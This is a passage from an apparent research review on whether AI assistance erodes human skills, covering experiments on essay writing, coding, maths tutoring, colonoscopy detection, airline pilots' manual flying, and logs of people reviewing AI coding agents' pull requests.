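There is a little evidence that the comparison group did better for reasons other than having just practised writing an essay by hand. Everyone had written a short unaided essay at the start, and the comparison group averaged about 3.8 on both that essay and the final one. These scores aren't strictly comparable, though, because the opening essay was shorter and on a different question. The adopters also don't appear to have rushed the final essay, since they spent slightly longer on it than the comparison group did.

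Another doubt is that the main analysis covers only 659 people, partly because the researchers removed 69 from the comparison group for essays that read as if AI had written them. They had no validated way to detect AI writing. But the difference stayed at 0.38 when they put these people back, and it never fell below 0.29 even when they restored the lowest scorers first. The experiment was not preregistered, although the researchers had written down their main comparison before analysing the data.

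The cause of the difference is less clear. The draft-first group produced its own argument, compared it with another, revised more and put in more effort, all of which might have helped. Adjusting for time and reported effort barely changed the result, but the design can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Liu and colleagues also describe the adoption instruction as deliberately extreme, so ordinary AI use may do less harm.

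They don't claim to have found lasting deskilling, and they shouldn't, because the delay was 20 minutes and disuse can't erode anyone's ability to argue in that time. The adopters may have got into a passive frame of mind that would have worn off by the next day. That passivity might still carry over from one task to the next for a reviewer who switches between flagged and unflagged work several times a shift.

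### Learning a programming library

Liu and colleagues tested adults on a skill they already had to some degree. Beginners face a different risk, that of never acquiring the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) examines this risk in software developers who were learning Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once.

The 52 developers, most of them junior, used Python every week but had never used Trio. They built two features, with or without an AI assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request. All knew a quiz would follow, and the researchers encouraged them to work fast.

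In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), participants took a quiz without AI a few minutes after a coding task. Those who had used AI for the task averaged 50%, and those who had coded by hand averaged 67%. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The effect of 0.74 standard deviations is large but imprecise. If the groups were the same size, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. One study that depends on this result, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), finds that cohorts of programmers differ in how they practise. Its own records can't show that AI caused the difference, so it uses the experiment as causal support. A replication with several hundred developers would be valuable.

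The gap was widest on debugging questions, where people had to find and diagnose an error in code. Debugging is the closest of the skills in these experiments to a reviewer's. Anthropic suggests that the hand-coding group learned to debug because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. An assistant that prevents errors also removes the chance to learn from them, and a dashboard that explains every fault might do the same.

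The average hides a wide spread. From screen recordings, the researchers sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | Below 40% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | Below 40% |
| Had the AI fix or verify code repeatedly | 4 | Below 40% |
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 65% or more |
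| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 65% or more |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% or more |

The people who asked only about concepts were also the second-fastest group, behind those who handed the assistant everything. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio, so their results don't show that asking for explanations protects learning. Anthropic makes no causal claim about these patterns. Each group had only two to seven people, so one unusual person could change its average substantially.

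### Mathematics practice with two AI tutors

A field experiment in schools avoids part of this problem, because the researchers themselves varied the kind of help students received. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, worked with nearly a thousand high-school students in three grades. Some practised mathematics with GPT Base, a chat interface to GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor, which had safeguards intended to protect learning, such as giving hints instead of full answers. A comparison group practised without AI.

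The students then took an exam without AI in the same class session. In the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had access. With GPT Tutor, this harm largely disappeared. The researchers suggest that students had used GPT-4 as a "crutch" and hadn't learned to solve the problems themselves.

Students who had used AI, including high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. This fits the account by Macnamara and colleagues in which good performance with an aid hides a lack of skill. It is also a reason not to rely on reviewers' own estimates of how well they would do without a dashboard.

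GPT Tutor did much better than GPT Base, but the result doesn't show that it taught students more than ordinary practice. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a more favourable result for AI help from an experiment with 274 people. Those who received ChatGPT's worked solutions to mathematics problems improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

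Both experiments report 17%, but by coincidence. In the school experiment, students who practised with AI did 17% worse than students who practised without it. In the experiment with worked solutions, 17% is a gain in learning. The comparison groups probably matter too. People who are stuck on a problem and get no help may learn very little, which makes it easier for any help to look effective.

### Removing part of the aid

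When a company redesigns its dashboard, reviewers usually lose one feature and keep the rest. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tested a similar partial loss with 297 workers who wrote two business briefs with an AI assistant (*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*).

For the first brief, half of the participants had extra panels. Before the AI wrote anything, the panels prompted them to specify the reader, purpose and desired outcome, and then to choose how to divide up the task. For the second brief, the panels disappeared but everyone kept the assistant, so the experiment tested whether people had learned to direct an AI, not whether they could write unaided.

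The group that had used the panels wrote slightly better briefs both times. On the second brief, its advantage was 0.07 points on a scale from 1 to 4, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.136. These scores came from an AI model and agreed only moderately with human ratings. Human raters scored a sample of the briefs and found a larger advantage on the second one, 0.43 points with an interval of 0.12 to 0.75. But they saw the headings and layout, which the AI model did not.

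The benefit seems to have carried over because people learned part of the routine that the panels had made them follow. On the second brief, the group that had used the panels gave the AI clearer goals and broke the task down more. Their instructions scored 14.4 out of 39, compared with 11.1 for the other group. Both groups spent about 11 minutes on that brief, so the advantage didn't come from working longer.

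With the panels present, participants took 28 minutes on average instead of 16, reported a heavier mental load and rated the AI as less helpful. Many reviewers will probably turn off a dashboard feature like this if it is optional. Even with a bonus for the best briefs, 40% of participants copied much of the task wording into their instructions for the second brief.

Kewenig and colleagues also contacted participants three days later and asked what each brief had been about. This delay was much longer than in the experiments on essays, programming and school mathematics. For the second brief, 54% of the returning members of the panel group could name a topic, compared with 38% of the others.

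However, about half the participants didn't return, and the panels could have multiplied the odds of remembering by anything from 1.02 to 17.6. The researchers also accepted answers that mixed up the two briefs. Remembering a topic is very different from retaining a skill, so this doesn't test the kind of retention that matters for reviewers.

### Which kinds of help left skill behind

| Help during practice | Comparison | Test | Result |
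|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting AI text (Liu and colleagues) | Writing alone | No AI, 15–20 minutes later | 0.38 points lower on a 7-point scale |
| Drafting first, then questioning the AI (Liu and colleagues) | Writing alone | No AI, 15–20 minutes later | 0.21 points higher, not significant after correction |
| Coding assistant (Shen and Tamkin) | Coding by hand | No AI, minutes later | 50% against 67% |
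| GPT Base (Bastani and colleagues) | Practice without AI | No AI, same session | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor (Bastani and colleagues) | Practice without AI | No AI, same session | Harm largely gone |
| ChatGPT's worked solutions | Practice without help | Learning gain after practice | 17% against 1.85% |
| Planning panels (Kewenig and colleagues) | The same AI without panels | Panels gone, AI still on | 0.07 points higher on a 4-point scale |

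The studies in the table differ in subject matter, participants and tests, so their effect sizes can't be ranked. The best evidence comes from Liu and Bastani, whose teams each varied the kind of help within one experiment. In both experiments, people who could take a finished answer did worse without the AI, while those who had to do more of the work themselves showed little or no harm.

A plausible explanation is that people keep or gain a skill if they still have to practice it while using the aid. Someone who adopts an AI's essay never has to form an argument, and a developer who hands over all the coding never has to understand the library. The guidance hypothesis implies something similar, although it comes from research on movement.

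More effort during practice doesn't always lead to more learning, though. Kewenig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples. They put in less effort while practising but wrote better letters in later unaided tests than people who had practised with web searches or personal feedback from human editors. Seeing a good example can evidently teach people something, as the worked solutions in mathematics did.

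The dashboard equivalent of a worked example would be a flag that shows the reviewer the edited purchase order, the original amount and the reason the change was wrong. A bare warning gives the reviewer much less to learn from. The advertising judges came fairly close to providing worked examples, since they cited the time, place and catalogue photo behind each product finding. But a reviewer could also accept a finding with one click, which is more like adopting the AI's essay. Those reviewers may have learned from some findings and just approved others.

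Drafting first has a more obvious equivalent for people using dashboards, who could record a verdict before seeing the flags. Kewenig and colleagues mention another study in which students who had to generate ideas before consulting a language model had no immediate advantage but improved the most on a later unassisted task. An employer who judged such a rule by the first week's productivity might therefore abandon it too early.

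The evidence that aids can build skill is weaker than the evidence that they can hinder it. GPT Tutor and drafting first mainly avoided harm, and the clearest gains came from examples and worked solutions made for learning. According to a review of earlier reviews that Kewenig and colleagues cite, publication bias and differences in method make any overall verdict on AI and learning premature. They also cite university records that showed no significant effect of ChatGPT's arrival on grades.

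### From producing answers to finding faults

In these experiments, people produced an essay, a program or a mathematical solution, or answered questions about one. A dashboard reviewer instead looks for faults in work that an AI system has already done, most of which is sound. None of the unaided tests measured the hit and false-alarm rates that would show whether a person can tell faulty items from sound ones.

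Essay writers who adopt AI text also hand over a different task, which is making the argument. An invoice reviewer would not have processed the invoices anyway, and instead hands over the search for suspicious runs and sometimes the decision about whether a run is acceptable. If the effects carry over to dashboards, the reviewer's ability to find suspicious runs should suffer most, but they might still be good at explaining a fault once someone has shown it to them.

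Even the debugging questions probably don't measure this difference. Someone answering a question about a bug usually knows there is something to find. When only 2% of the runs in a queue are faulty, a reviewer has to suspect an ordinary-looking run before debugging can begin, so someone could do well on the quiz and still approve the edited purchase order.

The learners also had an advantage over many reviewers because they could see from their tasks when they had gone wrong. A developer notices straight away when a program doesn't run, but the invoice reviewer who approves a bad run sees only the next row. Practising without flags may therefore teach a reviewer less than coding by hand taught the developers.

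A company with a system like Anoki's could test this fairly directly. Half its reviewers would see the system's findings from the start, and the other half would record a verdict before seeing them. After several weeks, everyone would review new ads without findings. The company could then use independent labels on those ads to calculate each group's d′, a measurement missing from all of these experiments.

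## Experienced professionals tested without their automation

The people in the withdrawal experiments had used their aid for minutes or hours. Doctors and airline pilots use theirs for months or whole careers, and many of them learned the job before the automation arrived. Studies of these professionals therefore come closer to testing for deskilling, but none of them randomly assigned people to work with or without automation for those months or years.

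### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark anything in the video that looks like a growth as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without this software after they had started using it regularly. Mitchell and colleagues cite this study in arguing that oversight degrades the overseer.

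The study's main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. The rate was 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) in the three months before the centres introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, it was 22.4% (145 of 648) in procedures done without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

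The 19 endoscopists had 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their centres were taking part in a randomised trial of the AI software, so it switched on or off automatically according to the date, and the doctors didn't choose when to work without it. This strengthens the comparison, because doctors who could choose might have used the software on difficult patients, leaving an unusual group to be examined without it.

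Budzyń and colleagues then adjusted for the patients' sex, age group and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, which hardly changed the result. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a detection rate of 28.4% corresponds to odds of 0.284 / 0.716, or about 0.40. Multiplying by 0.69 gives odds of about 0.27, or a detection rate of roughly 21.5%.

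### Was it the doctors or the patients?

Nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctor missed, so the adenoma detection rate can't show what share of patients with adenomas were correctly identified. Suppose 40% of patients had adenomas in both periods. Doctors would then have found them in 71% of those patients before AI and 56% afterwards, a serious loss. But if the share of patients with adenomas had fallen to about 32%, the same detection rates would imply no loss. Removing harmless growths also doesn't lower the rate, so doctors who became more reluctant to remove doubtful ones would score lower even if they noticed just as many growths.

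The later group of patients included more men, which should have raised detection, but the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. The adjustment accounted for age only by splitting patients at 60, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. However, detection fell at all four centres and for every recorded reason for referral, although none of the falls by reason was statistically significant.

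Workload is another possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, which may have left doctors tired or short of time. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland suspending its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. Those counts cover only diagnostic procedures, so total workload may have risen much less. Patients from the waiting list may also have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

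Season could also have affected the results. The earlier period began in September and the later one ran through the winter, and the study has no figures for the same months in another year.

The results from days with AI add to the doubt. A randomised trial of the same software had found that it raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, which would have taken the original 28.4% to about 34%. On days with AI, the Polish endoscopists reached only 25.3% (186 of 734). If they had come to depend on the software, detection should have fallen mostly on the days without it. A fall on both kinds of day looks more like a change in patients or working conditions. This evidence is only suggestive, because AI often helps less in ordinary practice than in trials.

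Budzyń and colleagues argue that if using AI lowers unaided performance, trials that compare AI days with non-AI days will overestimate its benefit. In their study, the rate with AI was 2.9 points higher than the unaided rate in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than the unaided rate before AI was introduced.

The fall was also much larger among the five female endoscopists, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, 26 of them examined by the women. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the fall was largest where detection had been highest, but not why the overall rate fell.

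Whatever the cause, the change didn't show up in the most serious findings. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and they found cancer in six patients in the first period and eight in the second.

### Lost skill or changed habits?

Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. The 734 AI-assisted procedures in the analysis average only about 39 per endoscopist, and the doctors were still doing almost half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI. They had plenty of unaided practice, so disuse is a poor explanation for the drop.

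Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter the journal published under the study's title, propose "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots growths, doctors may pay less attention to each frame of the video and more to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what a growth is. They think this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. They recommend tracking doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it.

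Levartovsky and Kopylov, whose letter appeared beside theirs, are more worried. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes moved a shorter distance across the image when AI was on, and infer that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. A doctor who kept that habit when working without AI would find fewer adenomas, even if they could still recognise them. But the Polish study didn't track gaze, so we can't tell from it whether this happened.

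The researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior", but in their reply to the letters, they called the work hypothesis-generating and said that better studies were needed to determine whether the effect was real. The more cautious description seems right. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel-cancer prevention, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, and Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that studies of harm from relying on AI don't establish how large or lasting that harm is.

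### Results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. This study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

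| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100–1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but three of them did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase. After adjustment for who did each procedure, the odds ratio was 1.03, almost no change. The software helped these doctors while it was on, but there is no good evidence that they learned anything from it.

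For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is consistent with unaided detection rates from about 23% to 31%, so a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. The Norwegian doctors could also have recovered during the last phase. The experienced ones each did between 47 and 260 unaided procedures in that phase, and the analysis averaged them all. A test in the first week after the software was removed might have given a lower score.

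There are other reasons not to treat the trial as a refutation. AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it. Some endoscopists also found its sound signal disturbing. If the Polish doctors were missing mainly very small adenomas, a measure that counts only growths of 5 mm or more would not detect the same problem in Norway.

A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish result, because its doctors also alternated between working with AI and without it. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023 at a Yokohama hospital that had installed the software in half its endoscopy rooms. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. Those who started with detection rates of 25% or more kept improving in the rooms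 without AI, and the others showed no significant change. In Poland, the centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls.

Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a small loss of skill. But the Yokohama result makes it less likely that every group of endoscopists who alternate in this way will get worse.

### Airline pilots in a simulator

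Aviation researchers have studied forgetting since at least 1971, when Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The trainees had largely kept their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, but not their ability to remember procedures, picture the aircraft's position or recognise abnormal situations.

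*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the same pattern held for airline pilots, who use automation but haven't stopped flying. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator session of about five hours. They flew into an airport that most of them didn't know, with a second pilot who carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

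The researchers tested hand-flying by switching off the autopilot and sometimes also the flight director, a display that shows pilots which control movements to make. They tested navigation by taking away the flight management computer, which stores the whole route and steps through it point by point, so pilots had to use radio beacons and a paper chart.

| Task without automation | Significant errors |
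|---|---|
| Holding the assigned course on arrival | 1 of 48 |
| Holding the assigned altitude on arrival | 5 of 48 |
| Holding the assigned speed on arrival | 7 of 48 |
| Tuning in a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the charted heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |

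With the autopilot on, pilots made no errors in holding course on arrival, one in holding altitude and four in holding speed. The difference from hand-flying wasn't statistically significant. They had more trouble controlling speed after abandoning a landing, when a lot happens at once. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' hand-flying skills as rusty but mostly intact.

The pilots did worse at navigation, and only one avoided all the errors the researchers were looking for. Nearly all of them tuned in the beacon and reached it, so they still knew how to work the equipment. They went wrong when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, tasks that Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work."

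The researchers also secretly disabled the software that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail three times. Pilots noticed and remarked on the problem in 47 of 48 cases, but they were much worse at dealing with it. When one altimeter gave wrong readings, only 11 of the 16 pilots checked another one, and 12 followed the faulty instrument more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots slowed or climbed until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

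These results don't prove that automation had eroded the pilots' skills, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Navigating by beacon may be harder than holding a course, in which case the same pilots might have made these mistakes twenty years earlier. The evidence for decline is the resemblance to the 1971 results and what the pilots said about practice. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but none practised navigating by beacon.

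Attention may also play a part. An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing lose the ability to do it themselves. That is plausible, but with 16 pilots the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Less able pilots might also be more distractible.

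### How well hand-flying really lasts

Other studies of hand-flying are less reassuring. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots, a much larger sample than in the 747 study, fly a precision approach by hand without the flight director. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. *Stirring the Pot*, which compared captains and first officers on short-haul and long-haul fleets, also linked fine control to recent practice, especially among long-haul crews.

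The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. They fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate on all five, yet believed they were still highly skilled.

The findings disagree partly because some researchers mark more strictly than others. Casner and colleagues counted an altitude error only when a pilot strayed more than 300 feet, so a pilot could become noticeably less precise without making a recorded error. Pilots seem to keep enough hand-flying skill for a routine flight, but they need regular practice to stay precise.

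### Which skills fade, and in whom

Of the three kinds of skill in these studies, manual skill held up best, provided people had first learned it thoroughly. Reasoning about a changing situation did worst, although without a baseline, the poor results could partly reflect how hard such reasoning is. The evidence on perceptual skill, such as spotting an adenoma, conflicts. Unaided detection fell in Poland, stayed about the same in Norway, and held up or improved in Yokohama.

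Reading traces takes little manual skill, so the reassuring result about hand-flying barely applies to reviewers. They need perception to notice that an agent edited a purchase order, and reasoning to work out whether it should have. The pilots' mistakes suggest that a reviewer could remember how to search a trace but lose track of what the agent was supposed to be doing at that point.

Long experience didn't reliably protect professionals from losing skill. All the Polish endoscopists were veterans, and pilots with thousands of hours made basic navigation errors. Starting skill still matters. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings on hand-flying may not apply to pilots whose training puts less emphasis on it. More encouragingly for beginners, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees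 who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. But their study was retrospective and compared only six endoscopists.

The kind of practice seems to matter as well as the amount. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training handled the failures no better than pilots who hadn't. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't transfer to others. Reviewers who rehearse with the same planted errors every quarter could similarly be unprepared for different ones.

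Under US rules, a pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers, but permission to fly by instruments, which demands more thought, lapses after only six months. An employer could similarly limit how long reviewers work between unaided tests, though nobody has the data to say how long that should be.

### Using an aid and supervising a system

An endoscopist using AI still steers the camera, searches the bowel wall and decides what to remove. The software only adds marks to the picture, so testing the doctor without it measures skill they use every day. A dashboard reviewer may have no equivalent unaided job, because nobody can read a thousand full traces. Hiding the flags tests the reviewer's judgement on a sample of traces, but it doesn't recreate their normal work.

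An airline pilot with the autopilot and flight computer on is supervising a system that does the task, which is much closer to reviewing an AI agent. But Casner and colleagues mostly tested whether pilots could do the task themselves. The equivalent for the invoice reviewer would be processing the forty invoices by hand. Someone could be good at that and bad at catching an agent's mistakes, or the reverse.

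The instrument failures most resemble a reviewer's problem, because something was wrong and no warning appeared. Pilots noticed nearly all of them, which is encouraging, but they were flying by those instruments and met three failures in one session, so they had a much better chance of noticing than a reviewer working through a queue.

The pilots' failure to check a second instrument probably applies more directly to people who review AI work on a dashboard. A reviewer makes the same mistake when they read that an update succeeded but don't open the invoice to compare the amounts. The pilots had trained to fly without these aids, unlike a reviewer who has only ever worked with the dashboard.

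## Activity records of people reviewing AI output at work

Few employers put their reviewers through anything like the pilots' simulator session, but most have logs of what each reviewer approved, what they wrote and when. These logs cover thousands of real decisions over months of ordinary work, so they are an obvious place to look for signs that reviewers are getting better or worse, though they rarely record whether a decision was right.

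### Approval rises with experience

AI coding agents now submit work to open-source projects as pull requests, proposed code changes that a project can accept (merge) or reject. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times. These reviewers did 11,429 reviews over about seven months, with a median of 17 each. A review could approve the pull request, request changes or just comment.

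| Measure | Comparison | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | First and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that approved the change | First and second half | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | First and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from submission to review | First and second half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The 6.7-point rise between halves is more trustworthy than the headline 14.5-point rise between tenths because it compares each reviewer with themselves. For the tenths, Yu and colleagues pooled everyone's reviews, ordered them by their place in each person's history and cut the list into ten parts. If they measured place by a plain count, the last tenth would probably come only from the 52 people who did 50 or more reviews, and those people may always have approved more.

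Reviewers' approval rates rose by an average of 6.1 points (standard deviation 25 points), with a 95% interval of about 4 to 9 points, so the group did change. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% less, but it's impossible to tell from the log which of them had really changed. For someone with 17 reviews who approves a third of the time, luck alone would move the approval rate by about 23 points (one standard deviation) between the first and second halves of their reviews.

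An approval rate of 28% also sounds stricter than it is, because it is a share of reviews and one pull request can have several. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, used the same collection of pull requests, called AIDev, and found that those from GitHub's Copilot agent received an average of 3.6 human reviews each. If reviewers comment on a pull request a few times and then approve it, one review in 3.6 is an approval, or 28%, which happens to match the early approval rate for Copilot. A rise to 37% would then mean that reviewers needed 2.7 reviews per approval instead of 3.6, and the same changes could have been approved in the end.

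### The controls for date, size and human-written code

Approval might have risen because agents improved during 2025. To separate experience from date, Yu and colleagues fitted a model of roughly this form to each reviewer's history:

log odds of approval = a + b × reviews done so far + c × days since 1 January

The model worked for 343 people. The average coefficient was +0.11 for experience (b) and −0.007 for date (c), and the researchers concluded that experience caused the trend. But experience and date always rise together in one person's record, and 17 reviews are far too few to separate their effects. The two averages may also be on different scales. If c is per day, it adds up to −0.7 over 100 days, enough to lower an approval rate from 42% to about 26%, so the date may matter too. A better test would compare people who started at different times, such as one person's tenth review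 in March with another's in July.

It is easier to rule out that people approved more because they had less to read, since the median pull request didn't shrink over the months. The work didn't obviously get easier either. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that projects accepted 82% of agents' documentation changes but only 66% of their new features, and that Copilot and another agent, Devin, shifted towards features over time.

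For comparison, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7% of the time and human code 37.8% of the time. By June, the approval rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' code was about 10 percentage points higher. So the rise in approvals of agents' code wasn't simply due to reviewers becoming more lenient overall.

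This does not rule out the main alternative explanation, though, which is that the agents' code improved. The mix of agents also changed. In the sample that Pinna and colleagues analysed, Devin's pull requests go back to December 2024, while those from Copilot, Codex and Cursor start only in May 2025. The January figure is therefore mostly about Devin, while the June figure covers several products. Human code may have changed too, if people handed routine jobs to agents and kept the contentious ones.

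Results also differed by agent. People reviewing Copilot's output became 9.1 points more approving (95% interval 5.8 to 12.3), but the intervals for Devin, Codex and Cursor all include zero. Copilot's records cover about eleven weeks, so the clearest evidence of change comes from people getting used to a new product.

Yu and colleagues separately analyzed people who had reviewed more than one agent. These reviewers' approval of Copilot, Codex and Devin rose by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points, which suggests that the reviewers changed rather than one particular agent. But the analysis covers only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and all the agents received updates that year.

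### Justified trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues offer three explanations: reviewers may have learned that agents' code is usually good, been overworked, or stopped looking closely after many uneventful reviews. They favour the last, which they call reflexive habituation, combined with a growing workload.

Their main argument is that comments fell as approvals rose. They reason that people who merely trusted the agents more would approve more but inspect just as carefully. That doesn't follow, since checking less is sensible when errors become rarer and each check is less likely to find one. The argument also treats comments as a measure of inspection, but a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong has nothing to write.

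Comments per review may have fallen largely because more reviews were approvals, if approvals carry fewer comments than other reviews. Suppose an approval carries 0.2 comments on average and any other review carries 1.32. At the early approval rate of 27.9%, that gives 1.01 comments per review, which matches the observed figure. At 42.4%, it gives 0.85. The higher approval rate would then account for nearly three quarters of the fall to 0.79, even if everyone read as closely as before. The invented averages are consistent with another finding, that reviewers whose approval rates stayed steady wrote as many comments as before.

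People could also be getting better at the job. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 28% of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool, such as an instruction to fix a failed check. A reviewer who has learned to direct an agent with five words instead of twenty will look less engaged in the log.

The longer waits are some evidence for the workload explanation. But each wait starts when the agent submits the change, so it includes nights, weekends and time in the queue, and doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. If backlogs led people to approve more, longer waits should go with more approvals, but that correlation was only 0.08, which chance could easily produce.

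Habituation may still be the right explanation. In the flight simulations, people paid less attention to automation that behaved predictably, and code reviewers probably do the same. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code over time, and without one their data can't show whether habituation is the explanation.

### Why a verdict needs a measure of quality

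The example below shows how much the missing measure matters. It treats each review as a yes-or-no verdict on whether the code was ready to accept. All its figures are invented, except the approval rates they reproduce.

| Situation | Code not ready | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Approval rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 74% | 90% | 20% | 28% | 2.1 |
| Code improves, reviewers don't change | 54% | 90% | 20% | 42% | 2.1 |
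| Reviewers become more reluctant to reject | 74% | 76% | 8% | 42% | 2.1 |
| Reviewers become worse at spotting faults | 74% | 71% | 20% | 42% | 1.4 |
| Code improves and reviewers become better | 61% | 92% | 5% | 42% | 3.0 |

Approval rises from 28% to 42% in every case, while sensitivity (d′) stays the same, falls by a third or rises by almost half. An approval rate depends on both the quality of the work and the skill of the reviewer, so the rate alone can't separate the two.

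Researchers can get some idea of quality from what happens after a merge. Kraishan checked whether projects reverted (undid) changes within 90 days. The rate was 6.1% for Codex, 12.5% for Copilot and 14.5% for Devin, compared with 11.5% for human code. These are averages for each product, so they don't show whether experienced reviewers let more bad changes through. Matching each approval to the reviewer's experience at the time could test this. The measure is rough because it relies on the wording of later commits to one file and misses unannounced rewrites. It also covers only code that projects accepted, so it can't show how often reviewers rejected good work.

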